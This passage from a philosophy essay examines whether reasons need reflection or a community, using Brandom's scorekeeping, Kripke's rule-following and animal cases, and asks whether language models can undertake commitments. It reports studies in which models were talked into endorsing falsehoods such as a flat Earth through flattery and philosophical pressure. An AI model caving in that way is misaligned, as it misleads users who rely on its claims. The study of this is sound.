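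In the best-known sentence of the essay, in section 36, Sellars says that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the *space of reasons*, which is a matter of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than to describe it empirically. An engineer could describe everything about how the thermometer works, including how often it is wrong, without mentioning anything that the thermometer can justify. We could have a similar description of Ruth's brain and still not know whether she was entitled to her opinion of the applicant.

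Brandom, in *Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, discusses a parrot that squawks something like "That's red" exactly when a competent observer would say it. He thinks the parrot and the observer share a reliable disposition to respond differently to different things, which can be described in purely physical terms. But the observer also knows what she is saying. She can conclude that the thing is coloured, and unlike the parrot, which could squawk "That's green" a moment later and have nothing to take back, she can't go on to call it green all over without taking something back.

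Sellars's requirement seems to lead to a regress. Suppose Jones must know that his colour reports are reliable before he can know by looking that anything is green. He could presumably learn that they are reliable only by observing many occasions on which he said "green" and was right. But to know about those occasions by observation, he would already have had to know that his reports were reliable. Sellars replies that Jones didn't need to know anything on those occasions. As a child he merely acquired the habit of saying "green" when he saw green things. He can now remember those occasions and cite them as evidence that his reports are reliable.

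This gets rid of the regress, but a three-year-old who says that the grass is green has probably never wondered whether her colour reports are reliable. On Sellars's account she doesn't know that the grass is green, which is hard to believe. Brandom, by contrast, allows that someone can know something by being reliable, without being able to show that she is, as long as somebody else can. One of his examples is an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery by looking, but can't say how.

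Owen may be like this expert. Suppose his colleague has gone through the files and found that the applicants who gave Owen a bad feeling nearly always did badly when another firm hired them. The colleague can then reason from Owen's feeling to the conclusion that this applicant would do badly. On Brandom's version, Owen might count as knowing that the applicant would do badly. But only his colleague can give the reason that supports this conclusion.

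### Keeping score

Brandom developed Sellars's metaphor into a detailed account of what people do when they give reasons, mainly in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Someone who asserts something takes on a *commitment*, which means she must answer for what she has said and for what follows from it. She can have this commitment without an *entitlement*, which is the right to make the claim. A man who announces that the last train leaves at midnight, but has no idea where he got this from, is committed to the claim but not entitled to it.

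Brandom calls it *scorekeeping* when people keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements. Nobody has to write the score down. It shows in what people do, for instance in whether Ruth's manager, Helen, repeats what Ruth has told her or checks it first. An exchange of reasons then goes roughly as follows:

1. A speaker makes a claim. Her hearers treat her as entitled to it unless they have some reason not to.
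2. Someone challenges her, usually by making a claim that is incompatible with hers.
3. She defends her claim by giving a reason for it, by referring the challenger to whoever told her, or by pointing out that she was in a position to see for herself.
4. If her defence fails, she repairs the claim, by changing it into one that she can defend, or withdraws it.

Brandom treats people as entitled to their claims by default. Otherwise, nobody could rely on a claim until its maker had defended it, and the defence would itself need defending. A challenge also needs some entitlement, so a child who replies "Why?" to everything has not shown that his parents are entitled to none of their claims.

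On this account, understanding a claim means knowing how to use it in such exchanges. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, says this involves knowing what follows from the claim, what would justify it, and what it rules out. All of these depend on what else one accepts. In one of Brandom's examples, "it's red" is a reason to think a berry is ripe if it is a raspberry, but unripe if it is a blackberry.

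Suppose Ruth has read only the first page of the CV and Helen has read both pages. The table follows a short conversation between them.

| Move | Ruth's record | Helen's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ruth says that the applicant is unsuitable. | Ruth is committed to "unsuitable" and entitled to it. | Ruth is committed to "unsuitable" and, by default, entitled to it. |
| 2. Helen says that the applicant looks suitable to her, and asks for Ruth's reason. | Ruth is still entitled to "unsuitable" but owes Helen a reason. Helen is committed to "suitable" but not entitled to it. | Ruth is committed to "unsuitable", but her entitlement is in doubt. Helen is committed to "suitable" and entitled to it. |
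| 3. Ruth says that the applicant has no management experience. | Ruth is committed to "no experience" and "unsuitable", and entitled to both. | Ruth is committed to both claims and entitled to neither. |
| 4. Helen says that the second page lists three years as head of a department. Ruth looks, and agrees. | Both are committed and entitled to "head of a department". Ruth remains committed to her earlier claims but is no longer entitled to them. | The same. |
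| 5. Ruth withdraws both of her earlier claims. | Ruth is committed only to "head of a department". Helen is committed to that and to "suitable", and entitled to both. | The same. |

After the third move, the two records match on what Ruth has said but differ on whether she has any right to say it. Brandom regards such differences as essential to claims. A claim can have one significance for the person who makes it and another for someone who attributes it to her, because each uses her own other beliefs to work out what follows from it and what counts against it.

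Ruth could have repaired her claim at the fifth move. If the department turned out to consist of two people, she could say that the applicant has too little management experience for a team of twelve, and Helen would have to answer that. But Ruth can't both agree about the second page and leave "no management experience" in the file. She would still be committed to that claim, but Helen would be right to ignore it.

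People are also committed to more than they have in mind. Suppose that last year Ruth promoted Tom, who had never managed anyone, to run a team of the same size. Helen can point out that if a lack of experience makes the applicant unsuitable, it made Tom unsuitable too. Ruth may never have connected the two cases, but she now has to explain the difference or admit that one of her decisions was wrong. In this respect, Brandom's view is almost the reverse of the view that a reason must be open to its owner's reflection, because other people may recognise Ruth's commitments before she does.

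We can't use Brandom's account to find out why someone did something, because scorekeeping tracks whether a person can justify a claim, not what the claim was based on. Suppose that Ruth rejected the applicant because of her surname and noticed the gap in the CV afterwards. If there had been no second page, Ruth could have defended the rejection by citing the gap, and Helen would have recorded her as entitled to it. Both records would have been in order, but neither would have contained the reason for which Ruth acted. So even if Brandom is right about which creatures can have reasons, we need something else to determine which of her reasons Ruth acted on.

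Philosophers have also questioned whether the account's basic terms are clear. Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison can't be right, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. The table shows a difficulty with the comparison. We normally assume that someone who is obliged to do something is also permitted to do it, but after the fourth move Ruth is committed to a claim without being entitled to it, and the account depends on this being possible. It may be better to think of a commitment as like a debt, which people can take on without having the money to pay it.

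### Being right and seeming right

Ruth could presumably keep score of her own claims. To show that reasons require other people, Brandom's side needs an argument that she couldn't do this if she had always been alone. The usual argument comes from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which Saul Kripke interpreted in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

Wittgenstein observed that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it. If it were, nobody could be mistaken about whether they were following a rule. So if someone follows a rule, something must determine what it requires, regardless of what she thinks it requires.

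Kripke asks what that could be. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says that by "plus" you have always meant another function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;  
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

If the sceptic is right, you should have answered 5. This is absurd, but all your past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. It doesn't help to reply that you learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

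Kripke argues that your disposition to answer 125 can't be what makes it true that you meant plus, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If you regularly forget to carry when you are tired, it doesn't follow that you mean a function for which forgetting to carry gives the right answer. Your dispositions are also finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. More generally, the question was what you *should* say, and a disposition determines only what you *will* say.

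On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about a person, considered on her own, settles what she meant. Other people are justified in saying that she means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when her answers differ. If we consider her in isolation, there is nothing to correct her against, and whatever seems right to her is right. Kripke says that we can still describe Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, as following rules if we apply our own community's tests to him.

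Simon Blackburn replied in "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984) that a community has the same problem. Its members have given only finitely many answers, and these fit quus as well as plus. A sceptic who can ask what makes your present use of "plus" faithful to your past use can also ask what makes it faithful to your neighbour's. And if being right is no different from seeming right to me, it is not clear why it should differ from seeming right to all of us, though whole communities have been wrong about arithmetic and much else.

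Blackburn also thinks that an individual can treat some of her own responses as mistakes. A woman who has lived alone since infancy might cut a notch in a tree every morning to predict the full moon. One month the moon is full two days earlier than she predicted from the notches. She goes back over them, remembers that she was ill, and adds the two she missed. This seems to be a correction, and her grounds for it came from the moon rather than from a community. A sceptic can still ask what determines that she is counting and not "quounting", but he can ask the same about anyone else.

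Another reply appeals to biology. Ruth Garrett Millikan's example, in a 1990 paper, is the male hoverfly, which chases females by turning through an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across his eye. We can invent a bizarre rule that fits everything hoverflies have ever done and differs from the real one only in situations that have never come up. But according to Millikan, the bizarre rule doesn't explain why there are hoverflies. Earlier males found mates because they turned as the real rule describes, and present-day males inherited the mechanism for that reason. Turning this way is therefore the mechanism's function. A male that turns the wrong way has failed by this standard, even though other hoverflies don't criticize him for it.

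Millikan's reply provides a standard that differs from what the animal actually does, which Kripke's sceptic said we could not have. The standard may be imprecise, because evolution would have favoured the same mechanism whether its function was to intercept females or to intercept small moving specks that were usually females, and philosophers disagree about whether biology distinguishes these. A defender of Sellars will add that a failure to perform a function is not a mistake in reasoning. A heart that beats irregularly also fails to do what hearts are for, but it hasn't got anything wrong, and the hoverfly can't treat his bad turn as a mistake.

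But the woman with the notches can notice when she has fallen short of a standard and correct herself. If function can provide that standard, it is hard to see what is left for the community to contribute. Other people catch mistakes that we miss, and in practice we learn to give reasons by talking to them, but that doesn't show that reasons would be impossible without them. I think the argument from norms to community fails as a proof, though it may still describe how creatures like us came to have reasons.

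In Brandom's version of the view, people institute norms by treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect. Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, argues that this account doesn't distinguish norms from regularities of behaviour. If Helen treats Ruth as no longer entitled to her claim, that may only mean that Helen is now disposed to check what Ruth tells her. In that case Brandom has explained one set of dispositions by another, and Kripke's objection to dispositions applies to both.

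Brandom can answer that Helen may also be right or wrong to treat Ruth in this way, and that he never meant to explain norms in terms of something that isn't normative. He also denies that the majority is always right. Each scorekeeper distinguishes what others *take* themselves to be entitled to from what they are entitled to, and no one's score is official. This position is consistent, but it makes the account awkward to apply to a machine, because we can't discover whether something is a player just by observing what it does unless we already know which behaviour to interpret as undertaking a commitment.

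### Reasons that bind other people

In its weaker form, the claim that reasons are public means that every reason can in principle be shared. Korsgaard makes a stronger claim in *The Sources of Normativity*, that reasons are public in their *force*, so that my reasons can also be reasons for you.

Suppose the applicant needs the job because she is behind on her rent, which gives her a reason to apply. Ruth can understand this reason, repeat it to Helen and agree that it is a good one. On the weaker claim, it doesn't follow that Ruth has a reason to do anything. On Korsgaard's view, the applicant's need also gives Ruth some reason to act. It may not be a reason to hire the applicant, but it might be a reason to give her a prompt answer.

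Korsgaard draws on Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language only one person could understand. She thinks private reasons are impossible in a similar way, and that we already take one another's reasons into account whenever we talk. When a student and a teacher try to find a time to meet, the student's class at two o'clock counts for both of them. If someone calls out your name, you have a reason to stop, if only to say that you are too busy. And if a stranger asks you to stop hurting him, you can't hear his words as mere noise.

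These examples are hard to deny, but they don't show that understanding a reason always gives it force for the person who understands it. A chess player may fully understand that her opponent moved the bishop to attack her queen, but this gives her no reason to help with the attack. The student and the teacher are different because they both want to meet. So the fact that language is public doesn't establish that the force of reasons is public too. Korsgaard needs a further premise, perhaps that the players must value each other as human beings. Sellars and Brandom need only the weaker claim, that language is public, for their account of justification. A machine could therefore satisfy their requirements even if neither we nor the machine cared what the other wants.

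### Tools and players

The philosophers Bert Heinrichs and Sebastian Knell argued in 2021 that AI systems are not in the space of reasons, although they can appear to be. They discuss a program that learned to classify skin lesions from 129,450 images and did as well as 21 dermatologists. If such a program reported that a mole was harmless, a patient would be inclined to treat this as a claim to knowledge and might conclude that he needn't see a doctor. But Heinrichs and Knell say that the program hasn't claimed anything, because it is a very sophisticated tool that can't undertake commitments. People also say that a thermometer "says" it is 21.8 degrees, without supposing that the thermometer is committed to that claim.

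Heinrichs and Knell think we are tempted to treat AI systems differently because these systems are so complex and detect patterns that we can't. The complexity also causes a practical problem. A doctor must be able to justify her diagnosis, and she may be unable to if she can't check the program's output. Heinrichs and Knell don't rule out that AI systems could one day undertake commitments, but they admit it is unclear how we would know.

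Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, replies that the complexity of neural networks doesn't prevent AI systems from being rational agents. In his view, a system belongs with the rest of us if it can take part in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. He seems right about complexity, since Helen can accept or reject Ruth's reasons without knowing how Ruth's brain works. But Heinrichs and Knell exclude AI systems on the grounds that they can't undertake commitments, not merely that they are complex. To answer this objection, one has to show either that playing the game requires nothing more than making the right moves or that machines can do whatever else it requires.

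The systems have also changed. Most of Heinrichs and Knell's examples could not answer questions. A customer could not ask a recommendation system whether the novel it suggested had a sad ending. Today's language models can answer questions and can also challenge people. If Ruth typed in the whole CV and her note about it, a model could probably point out the second page. Heinrichs and Knell partly anticipated this. Brandom had suggested that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, is an appropriate test, and Heinrichs and Knell replied that much conversation is politeness and involves no exchange of reasons. That is true, but it is a reason to make the test harder rather than to reject tests of this kind.

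*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) defends an updated version of the tool view, in which language models generate candidate moves in the game and people determine what standing those moves have. When the model at the third firm prints "no management experience", someone can adopt the words. If a recruiter there signs the rejection, she takes on the commitment, much as a minister does when reading out a speech that someone else wrote.

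This fits a distinction between what a sentence means and who is committed to it. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, use Brandom's theory to explain how the output of language models can be meaningful. They point out that the theory starts from the roles of sentences in inference, so they can stay neutral about whether models have intentions or minds. On this approach, "no management experience" can have its usual meaning when a model prints it, even if the model hasn't claimed anything, because English speakers know what follows from it and what would refute it.

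Another dispute is about whether training could make a model a participant in giving and asking for reasons. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* draws on Wittgenstein's remarks and Brandom's development of them to argue that current models only conform to regularities and don't respond to norms. But Sellars's Jones also began with mere verbal habits, and other people corrected him until he could justify what he said. Developers correct models too. Arai and Tsugawa describe a common method in which people rank a model's replies, a second program learns to predict the rankings, and training then adjusts the model to score higher with that program. *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* argues that models can learn to follow the rules of inference, but only to the extent that people hold them accountable for what they produce.

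Ranking a model's replies seems at best a very limited form of asking for and giving reasons. A child who says "green" when she sees something blue can ask why that was wrong, and soon she can correct her parents. The rankings only adjust the model's settings. They might give the model something like a function in Millikan's sense, but that function could be to produce replies that people approve of. If so, a rejection letter based on a misreading of the CV that no rater noticed would still fulfill it.

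### Whether a model can keep a commitment

Someone who undertakes a commitment must remember what she has said, or at least recognise it as hers when reminded. She must accept its consequences, and give it up if, and only if, someone refutes it.

Within a single conversation, models do fairly well at the first, because the earlier text is still part of their input. If Helen asks the model why it called the applicant unsuitable, it still has that claim to work on. But producing text doesn't change the model's settings, so a new conversation starts with an empty record unless the developer stores the old one and feeds it back in. Some products do store notes in this way, and that doesn't obviously disqualify them, because Ruth also looks things up in her files.

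A harder problem is to say who made the claim. The same language model may be running in thousands of conversations at once. In one, an applicant may read that she is well qualified, while in another a recruiter reads that she isn't. If one person had told them both these things, we would accuse that person of duplicity. With a model, it is unclear whether there is one speaker with incompatible commitments or thousands of speakers who know nothing of one another. Brandom's account needs a record for each speaker, and nothing about a language model shows how many records to keep.

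The consequences of a claim include what follows from it and what happens to the person who made it. Models can often work out the first kind when asked, but the second is more difficult. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Brandom's account to text that is more confident than the evidence behind it. Readers will draw further conclusions from the overstated claim, and the speaker will never have to answer for them. If Ruth makes too many unfounded claims, Helen will stop trusting her and may fire her. People can stop trusting a model too, and on Brandom's account that loss of authority is a real change in its standing. But if the rejection was unlawful, the firm, not the model, will have to compensate the applicant, and some philosophers conclude from such facts that machines can't testify.

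Muhammad tested whether a model would withdraw a claim. In November 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It replied that such companions have risks but can provide "genuine comfort", and that regulation would be better than a ban. He then asked it to reconsider the question in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model agreed that these were serious concerns, but said they only strengthened the case for regulation, as with social media and dating apps. Muhammad objects that it didn't explain why exploiting lonely people calls for regulation rather than a ban.

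Finally, Muhammad told the model to suppose long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and damage their mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict its earlier claim about benefits, and said a ban would become "more defensible" if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that the model could describe how a rational person would revise her view without clearly revising its own.

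I don't find this very convincing. Muhammad had presented no studies and had only asked what would follow if there were some. "If the data showed that, my view would be weaker" is a sensible answer, and a careful civil servant might have given it too. Muhammad concedes that his standard is strict and that his test is one short exchange. A better test would be to give the model a real document that contradicts something it has said, as Helen gave Ruth the second page, and see whether the model withdraws the claim and stops relying on it.

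Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, also tested whether models give up claims that nobody has refuted. They tried to talk models out of five things almost everyone believes: that the Earth is round, that people have landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. For each claim, they used the same series of 20 challenges and repeated the conversation five times.

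The challenges contained no evidence against the claims. In some, the researchers appealed to friendship, telling the model that partners should trust each other or share beliefs. In others, they argued philosophically, getting a model to admit that its convictions were only statistical products of its training and then arguing that it couldn't be sure about the Moon landings. They counted a model as having *capitulated* if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement.

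All of the October models gave in, usually within three to eight turns. One of them, DeepSeek Reasoner, agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk "just between us". Some of the February models did considerably better. They resisted the appeals to friendship, pointed out the trick in the argument, and stuck to their claim even when the user threatened to end the conversation. But the researchers eventually got every model to give in, mostly through the philosophical challenges.

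These results don't show how often models capitulate. The researchers counted a model as capitulating at a given turn if it did so in even one of the five conversations, and they did not separate models that endorsed a falsehood from those that suspended judgement. They excluded replies that were explicitly hypothetical, but a model might have been playing along without saying so. They also didn't try the same challenges on people. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, about three quarters of the participants gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line at least once, because everyone else in the room had given it. Most of them capitulated by a similar standard, but nobody concludes from this that they couldn't make commitments.

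According to Sokol and colleagues, the models held on to a claim when they had a rebuttal and gave it up when they didn't. At the point where they gave in, none of them said that they couldn't answer the argument but would keep the claim anyway. Most people would say this if a clever philosopher seemed to have proved that they didn't know that 2 + 2 = 4. On Brandom's account, people are entitled to such claims by default, so the models weren't being more rational than people by following the argument wherever it led. Someone who says only that you can't be certain has not given you a reason to think that 2 + 2 is anything other than 4, and you may keep your commitment without refuting him. The appeals to friendship are even weaker challenges, because whether two people are partners has no bearing on the shape of the Earth.

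The improvement between October and February suggests that this weakness isn't a permanent feature of language models. Sokol and colleagues say the important question is whether the models now also resist kinds of pressure that developers haven't trained them to resist. It also matters whether the models still respond to new information. A developer could get a perfect result in this experiment by training a model never to change its mind, but that model would still print "no management experience" after the applicant had sent in the second page of her CV.

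## The view that one can respond to reasons without reflecting on them

Suppose Owen rejected the applicant because she boasted in her covering letter about ignoring instructions. Over fifteen years he has hired several people who wrote similar letters, and most of them caused trouble. He has forgotten the letters, but such boasts now give him a bad feeling about whoever makes them. He can't identify his reason for rejecting the applicant or explain it to his colleague. Many philosophers would say that he still had a reason, and a fairly good one.

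On their view, someone acts or believes for a reason when a consideration moves her because it counts in favour of what she does or believes. The boast must cause Owen to reject the applicant *because* it is a reason to do so, not merely happen to be both a reason and a cause. A defender of reflection will say that this can happen only if Owen sees that the boast is a reason. Hofmann thinks a competence is enough, meaning a disposition, learned from experience, to respond to facts in the ways they support. Owen has a bad feeling about boasters because boasters have turned out badly. Their record makes the boast a reason to reject the applicant, and it also explains why the boast moves Owen, though he never thinks about it.

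Now suppose the applicant's foreign-sounding name put Owen off, and he picked up his aversion to such names from an uncle. The feeling might be just as strong, and he would say the same thing to his colleague. But a name is no evidence of how someone will manage a team, so nothing that counts in favour of rejecting her explains why he did.

### If the reasons had been different

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known test for telling such cases apart, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They wanted to know when people are morally responsible for what they do, but philosophers now apply similar tests to beliefs and feelings. The test has three steps:

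1. Identify the mechanism that actually produced the action, such as deliberation, habit or a hunch.
2. Imagine other situations in which the same mechanism operates but there is sufficient reason to act differently.
3. Work out whether the agent would register that reason, and whether he would act on it.

Fischer and Ravizza call registering a reason *receptivity* and acting on it *reactivity*. They require much more receptivity than reactivity. The agent must register a range of reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that other people can make sense of, but needs to act on such a reason in only one imagined situation. This allows for weakness of will. A smoker who knows all the reasons to stop, but would stop only if his doctor gave him a month to live, is still capable of acting on reasons.

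In Owen's case, we can ask what would happen to the feeling.

| Change to the application | If the boast caused the feeling | If the name caused the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| The letter contains no boast. | It goes. | It stays. |
| The letter explains that the instruction was to falsify safety records. | It weakens. | It stays. |
| The applicant has an English name. | It stays. | It goes. |

Either way, Owen is sensitive to something in the application. If the boast caused his feeling, the feeling changes when the case against the applicant changes, but if her name caused it, a different name would change the feeling even though the case against her stayed the same. Owen may not know which caused it, and a colleague with enough old files might find out before he does.

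The result depends on how we describe the mechanism. Owen's hunches about applicants in general may respond to many good reasons, even if he rejected this applicant because of her name, but his aversion to foreign names responds to none. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no general rule for deciding when two situations involve the same mechanism. The narrower description seems better here because we want to know why Owen rejected this applicant, not whether he is usually sensible.

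### Rats, chimpanzees and infants

The test doesn't require language. Glock (2019), in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals*, argues against "lingualism", the traditional view that creatures without language are capable only of "mere behaviour". He holds that reasons are objective conditions, not states of mind. On this view, a dog's reason for running is the danger, so the dog has to be aware of the danger but needn't be aware of its own beliefs. Glock also thinks that acting for a reason and reflecting on it are separate abilities.

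McDowell can accept much of this, since he already allows that the dog responds to something that is a reason and denies only that the dog responds to it *as* a reason. But some experiments with rats suggest that there is something in between responding to a reason and responding to it as a reason. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, describes rats that get food by approaching the place where it usually arrives and by pressing a lever that delivers it. The rats keep approaching the place even when experimenters arrange things so that approaching it prevents the food from coming, but they press the lever less when pressing it no longer delivers food.

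A hungry rat has a reason to press the lever because pressing it produces food. When the rat presses less because pressing no longer produces food, it is responding to what made pressing worthwhile. The rat can't step back and ask whether food is worth the effort, but it is doing more than reacting to a lever that happens to be useful. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson therefore count the pressing as intentional action, but not the approaching.

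Even the rats' lever pressing is only partly sensible. If experimenters put rats off sugar by making them associate it with nausea, the rats immediately approach the food area less. But they keep pressing the lever for sugar until they have encountered the sugar again and, in effect, reminded themselves that they no longer like it.

Hurley concludes that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons in some contexts that they can't carry over to others. Sarah Boysen studied a chimpanzee called Sheba, who could point to either of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in the dish she pointed to, and Sheba got the rest. She kept pointing to the fuller dish, so she got fewer sweets. Boysen had already taught her the numerals 1 to 4, and now replaced the sweets in the dishes with numerals. Sheba immediately began pointing to the smaller number,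 and usually got the larger reward. When Boysen put sweets in the dishes again, Sheba went back to pointing to the fuller one.

Hurley doubts that Sheba understood the rule all along and just couldn't stop herself from pointing at a pile of sweets. Her doubt comes from a later experiment in which some chimpanzees chose between a dish of sweets and a numeral. If the difficulty were temptation, it should have been worse when only one dish contained anything to eat, but three of the chimpanzees did as well as they did with two numerals. The other two did no better than chance, so this is not much evidence, and Hurley says her argument requires only that an animal's reasons could be confined to one context.

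In Hurley's view, a reason is an animal's own if two conditions are met. First, what the animal perceives and what it wants must combine flexibly, so that it can pursue one goal by different means and use one means for different goals. Hurley calls this *holism*. Second, the animal must be able to make mistakes. Neither condition requires the animal to be conscious of its reason, or to have concepts that it can apply to any subject. She thinks philosophers confuse a thin sense of "having reasons", which requires only a point of view from which an action makes sense, with a richer sense that requires conceptual thought.

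McDowell could reply that he was interested only in the richer sense. But then he and Hurley would agree about the rat, and he would need another argument to show that people never have reasons merely in the thin sense. Owen seems to be a counterexample to that claim.

Infants are an intermediate case, since they don't have language yet but will acquire it. Levy, in *Who is a Reasoner?*, discusses a study in which 14-month-olds watched an actor switch on a light panel with her head. They tended to copy her if her hands had been free, but not if her hands had been occupied. Levy finds it natural to say the infants reasoned that, because the actor used her head when she could have used her hands, this must be how the panel works. The psychologist Markus Paulus and his colleagues have since proposed a more mundane explanation. Infants need to lean on their hands to bend that far forward, and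 the actor's free hands were resting on the table, so the infants may have copied her in that condition because they could make the same movement. Both explanations fit the original results, so the fact that there was a good reason for a creature's response doesn't show that the creature responded for that reason.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to robbing Jim's owner, and after a struggle with his conscience he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men hunting for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck finds he can't give Jim up. He tells them the man is white, and afterwards despises himself for being weak.

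Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck acts for a good moral reason, which is that Jim is a person. During their journey Huck has talked with Jim, heard about his hopes and fears, and found that the two of them are much alike. This has changed how Huck sees Jim but not what he would say about slavery. When Huck has to decide what to do, Jim's humanity moves him, though he would never call it a reason.

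Someone might object that Huck merely felt sorry for a friend. Jonathan Bennett described the case this way in 1974, as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, with all the reasons on the side of the morality. Arpaly can reply that sympathy is one way people notice reasons. Whether Huck's sympathy worked this way depends on how he would have treated other companions. If he would have handed over a duller one without a qualm, he was protecting his own entertainment. Arpaly's explanation is better if he would have balked at handing over anyone he had come to know as he knew Jim. Twain gives a good deal of evidence for the second possibility, but Huck is a fictional character, so the evidence is limited to what the novel contains.

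Huck is a harder case than Owen for those who think that reasons must be open to reflection, because Huck does reflect. He considers the matter sincerely and decides that he ought to give Jim up. On Korsgaard's account, we act on a consideration by endorsing it, and Huck refuses to endorse the one that moves him. She might say that his lie was therefore not fully his own action, but it seems to be the best thing he does in the book. McDowell could point out that Huck is able to recognise his reason, since a patient abolitionist might have talked him round. That is probably true, but nobody had talked him round when he lied to the two men, so the ability doesn't explain why he lied.

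### Playing chess without thinking

Experts often act without thinking about what they are doing, and sometimes do worse when they think about it. In an exchange with McDowell that began in 2005, Hubert Dreyfus argued from this that experts don't act for reasons at all. He and his brother Stuart had asked an international chess master, Julio Kaplan, to play at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own. Dreyfus also cited Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who could no longer make an easy throw to first base once he started thinking about how he did it. In Dreyfus's view, the expert responds directly to the board or the ball, and reasons come in only when something goes wrong.

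McDowell replied that Dreyfus was wrong to picture reason as operating only when people detach themselves from what they are doing. A player who throws to first base without thinking still knows what he is doing, and his throw is still part of his practical reasoning. Knoblauch's trouble was that he had begun to attend to the movements of his arm, which doesn't show that reason had played no part in his earlier throws.

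Nagase (2026), in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, interprets McDowell as saying that reflection matters for how people acquire and maintain a skill, not for each use of it. For example, a chess player learns that it would be sensible to move her knight to a certain square if the queen weren't attacking that square. She improves by noticing how such features of a position bear on one another, and eventually she sees the right move at once. Nagase calls a capacity rational if its owner can improve it in this way. He accepts that such rationality comes in degrees and is not limited to humans.

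Dreyfus's evidence seems to count against the claim that Kaplan reflected on his moves, but not against the claim that he responded to reasons. If an enemy bishop had been covering the square Kaplan moved to, he would presumably have moved somewhere else, even while adding numbers. His moves depended on what made them good. Nagase's version of McDowell's view also fits Kaplan well, because chess masters spend years going over their games. It fits Owen less well, because he has never gone over his old decisions. If his sense of which applicants will cause trouble has improved, that is only because some past applicants did.

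Jenkin, in *Perceptual Learning and Reasons-Responsiveness*, answers Dreyfus with an example from Raymond Chandler's *Farewell, My Lovely*. The detective Philip Marlowe sees a man demand news of a woman named Velma, kill someone and flee. Marlowe then has a vague hunch that he should look for Velma rather than the killer. He can't say why, but his reason is plainly that the killer was fixated on her. Jenkin thinks this is a motivating reason and not a mere cause, because it justifies what Marlowe does. But justification isn't enough, since the killer's fixation would be a good reason to look for Velma even if Marlowe's hunch came from liking her name. The fixation is *his* reason because he wouldn't have had the hunch without it.

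### Loving Shakespeare

The people in these examples could in principle learn to say what moved them. But Ebels-Duggan (2017), in *Beyond Words*, argues that there are reasons no one can put fully into words. She compares two students who believe that Shakespeare is a great writer. One has memorised a list of great writers that includes him. The other has read the plays, perhaps with a good teacher, and gradually come to see how good they are. The first may be justified and may even know that Shakespeare is great, but the second has the better sort of reason, although he may find it much harder to state.

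Ebels-Duggan argues that his difficulty is more than a lack of practice. If a list of the plays' merits could give someone the whole of his reason, the teacher could have recited the list instead of having the class read the plays. She thinks love is similar, because nobody comes to love a person by accepting an argument that he is lovable. She disagrees with philosophers who conclude that there are no reasons for love, and that asking why you love someone is like asking why you have a headache. She replies that loving someone is partly being aware of his value, and a headache involves no such awareness. So someone can have adequate reasons for a commitment without being able to justify it, if justifying it means saying what the reasons are.

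This is a good argument against the demand that people be able to state their reasons in full, but a weaker one against the view that reasons must be sharable. The student can hand a friend *King Lear* and tell her to watch what happens to the Fool, and she may come to see what he sees. Brandom similarly lets people defend a claim by pointing out that they were in a position to see for themselves.

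The argument also doesn't support the idea that reasons can be unconscious. The second student's reason comes from his experience of the plays, and a creature that experienced nothing presumably couldn't have it. Owen could also misuse the argument by telling his colleague that you had to read the letter to understand. Ebels-Duggan grants that someone who can't explain his love may still marry the wrong person. To find out whether Owen appreciated something about the applicant or was merely prejudiced, his colleague would still have to ask what the feeling depended on.

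### What reflection rests on

So far the cases suggest that people sometimes respond to reasons without reflection. Hofmann makes the stronger claim that if reflection were always necessary, people would lose most of what they know by looking. He calls this the argument from *entanglement*, and his objection about Ruth and her grey folder is part of it:

1. People can hold beliefs and intentions for reasons, but not pains or visual experiences. A transition that ends in a belief or an intention is *reasoning*. One that ends in an experience is only an *inference*.
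2. Ruth's visual system moves by stages that she can't inspect from the light reaching her eyes to an experience of a grey folder. This is an inference. She then moves from the experience to the belief that the folder is grey. This is reasoning, and it is conscious, because she is aware of the experience.
3. Her reasoning gives her knowledge only if the inference went well. If the folder is really blue and the light has misled her, she will reason in exactly the same way and be wrong.
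4. To recognise her reason as a reason, she must therefore be able to tell that the inference went well.
5. Hofmann has already ruled out introspection, a colleague's word and what she knows about the lighting as ways of telling this.
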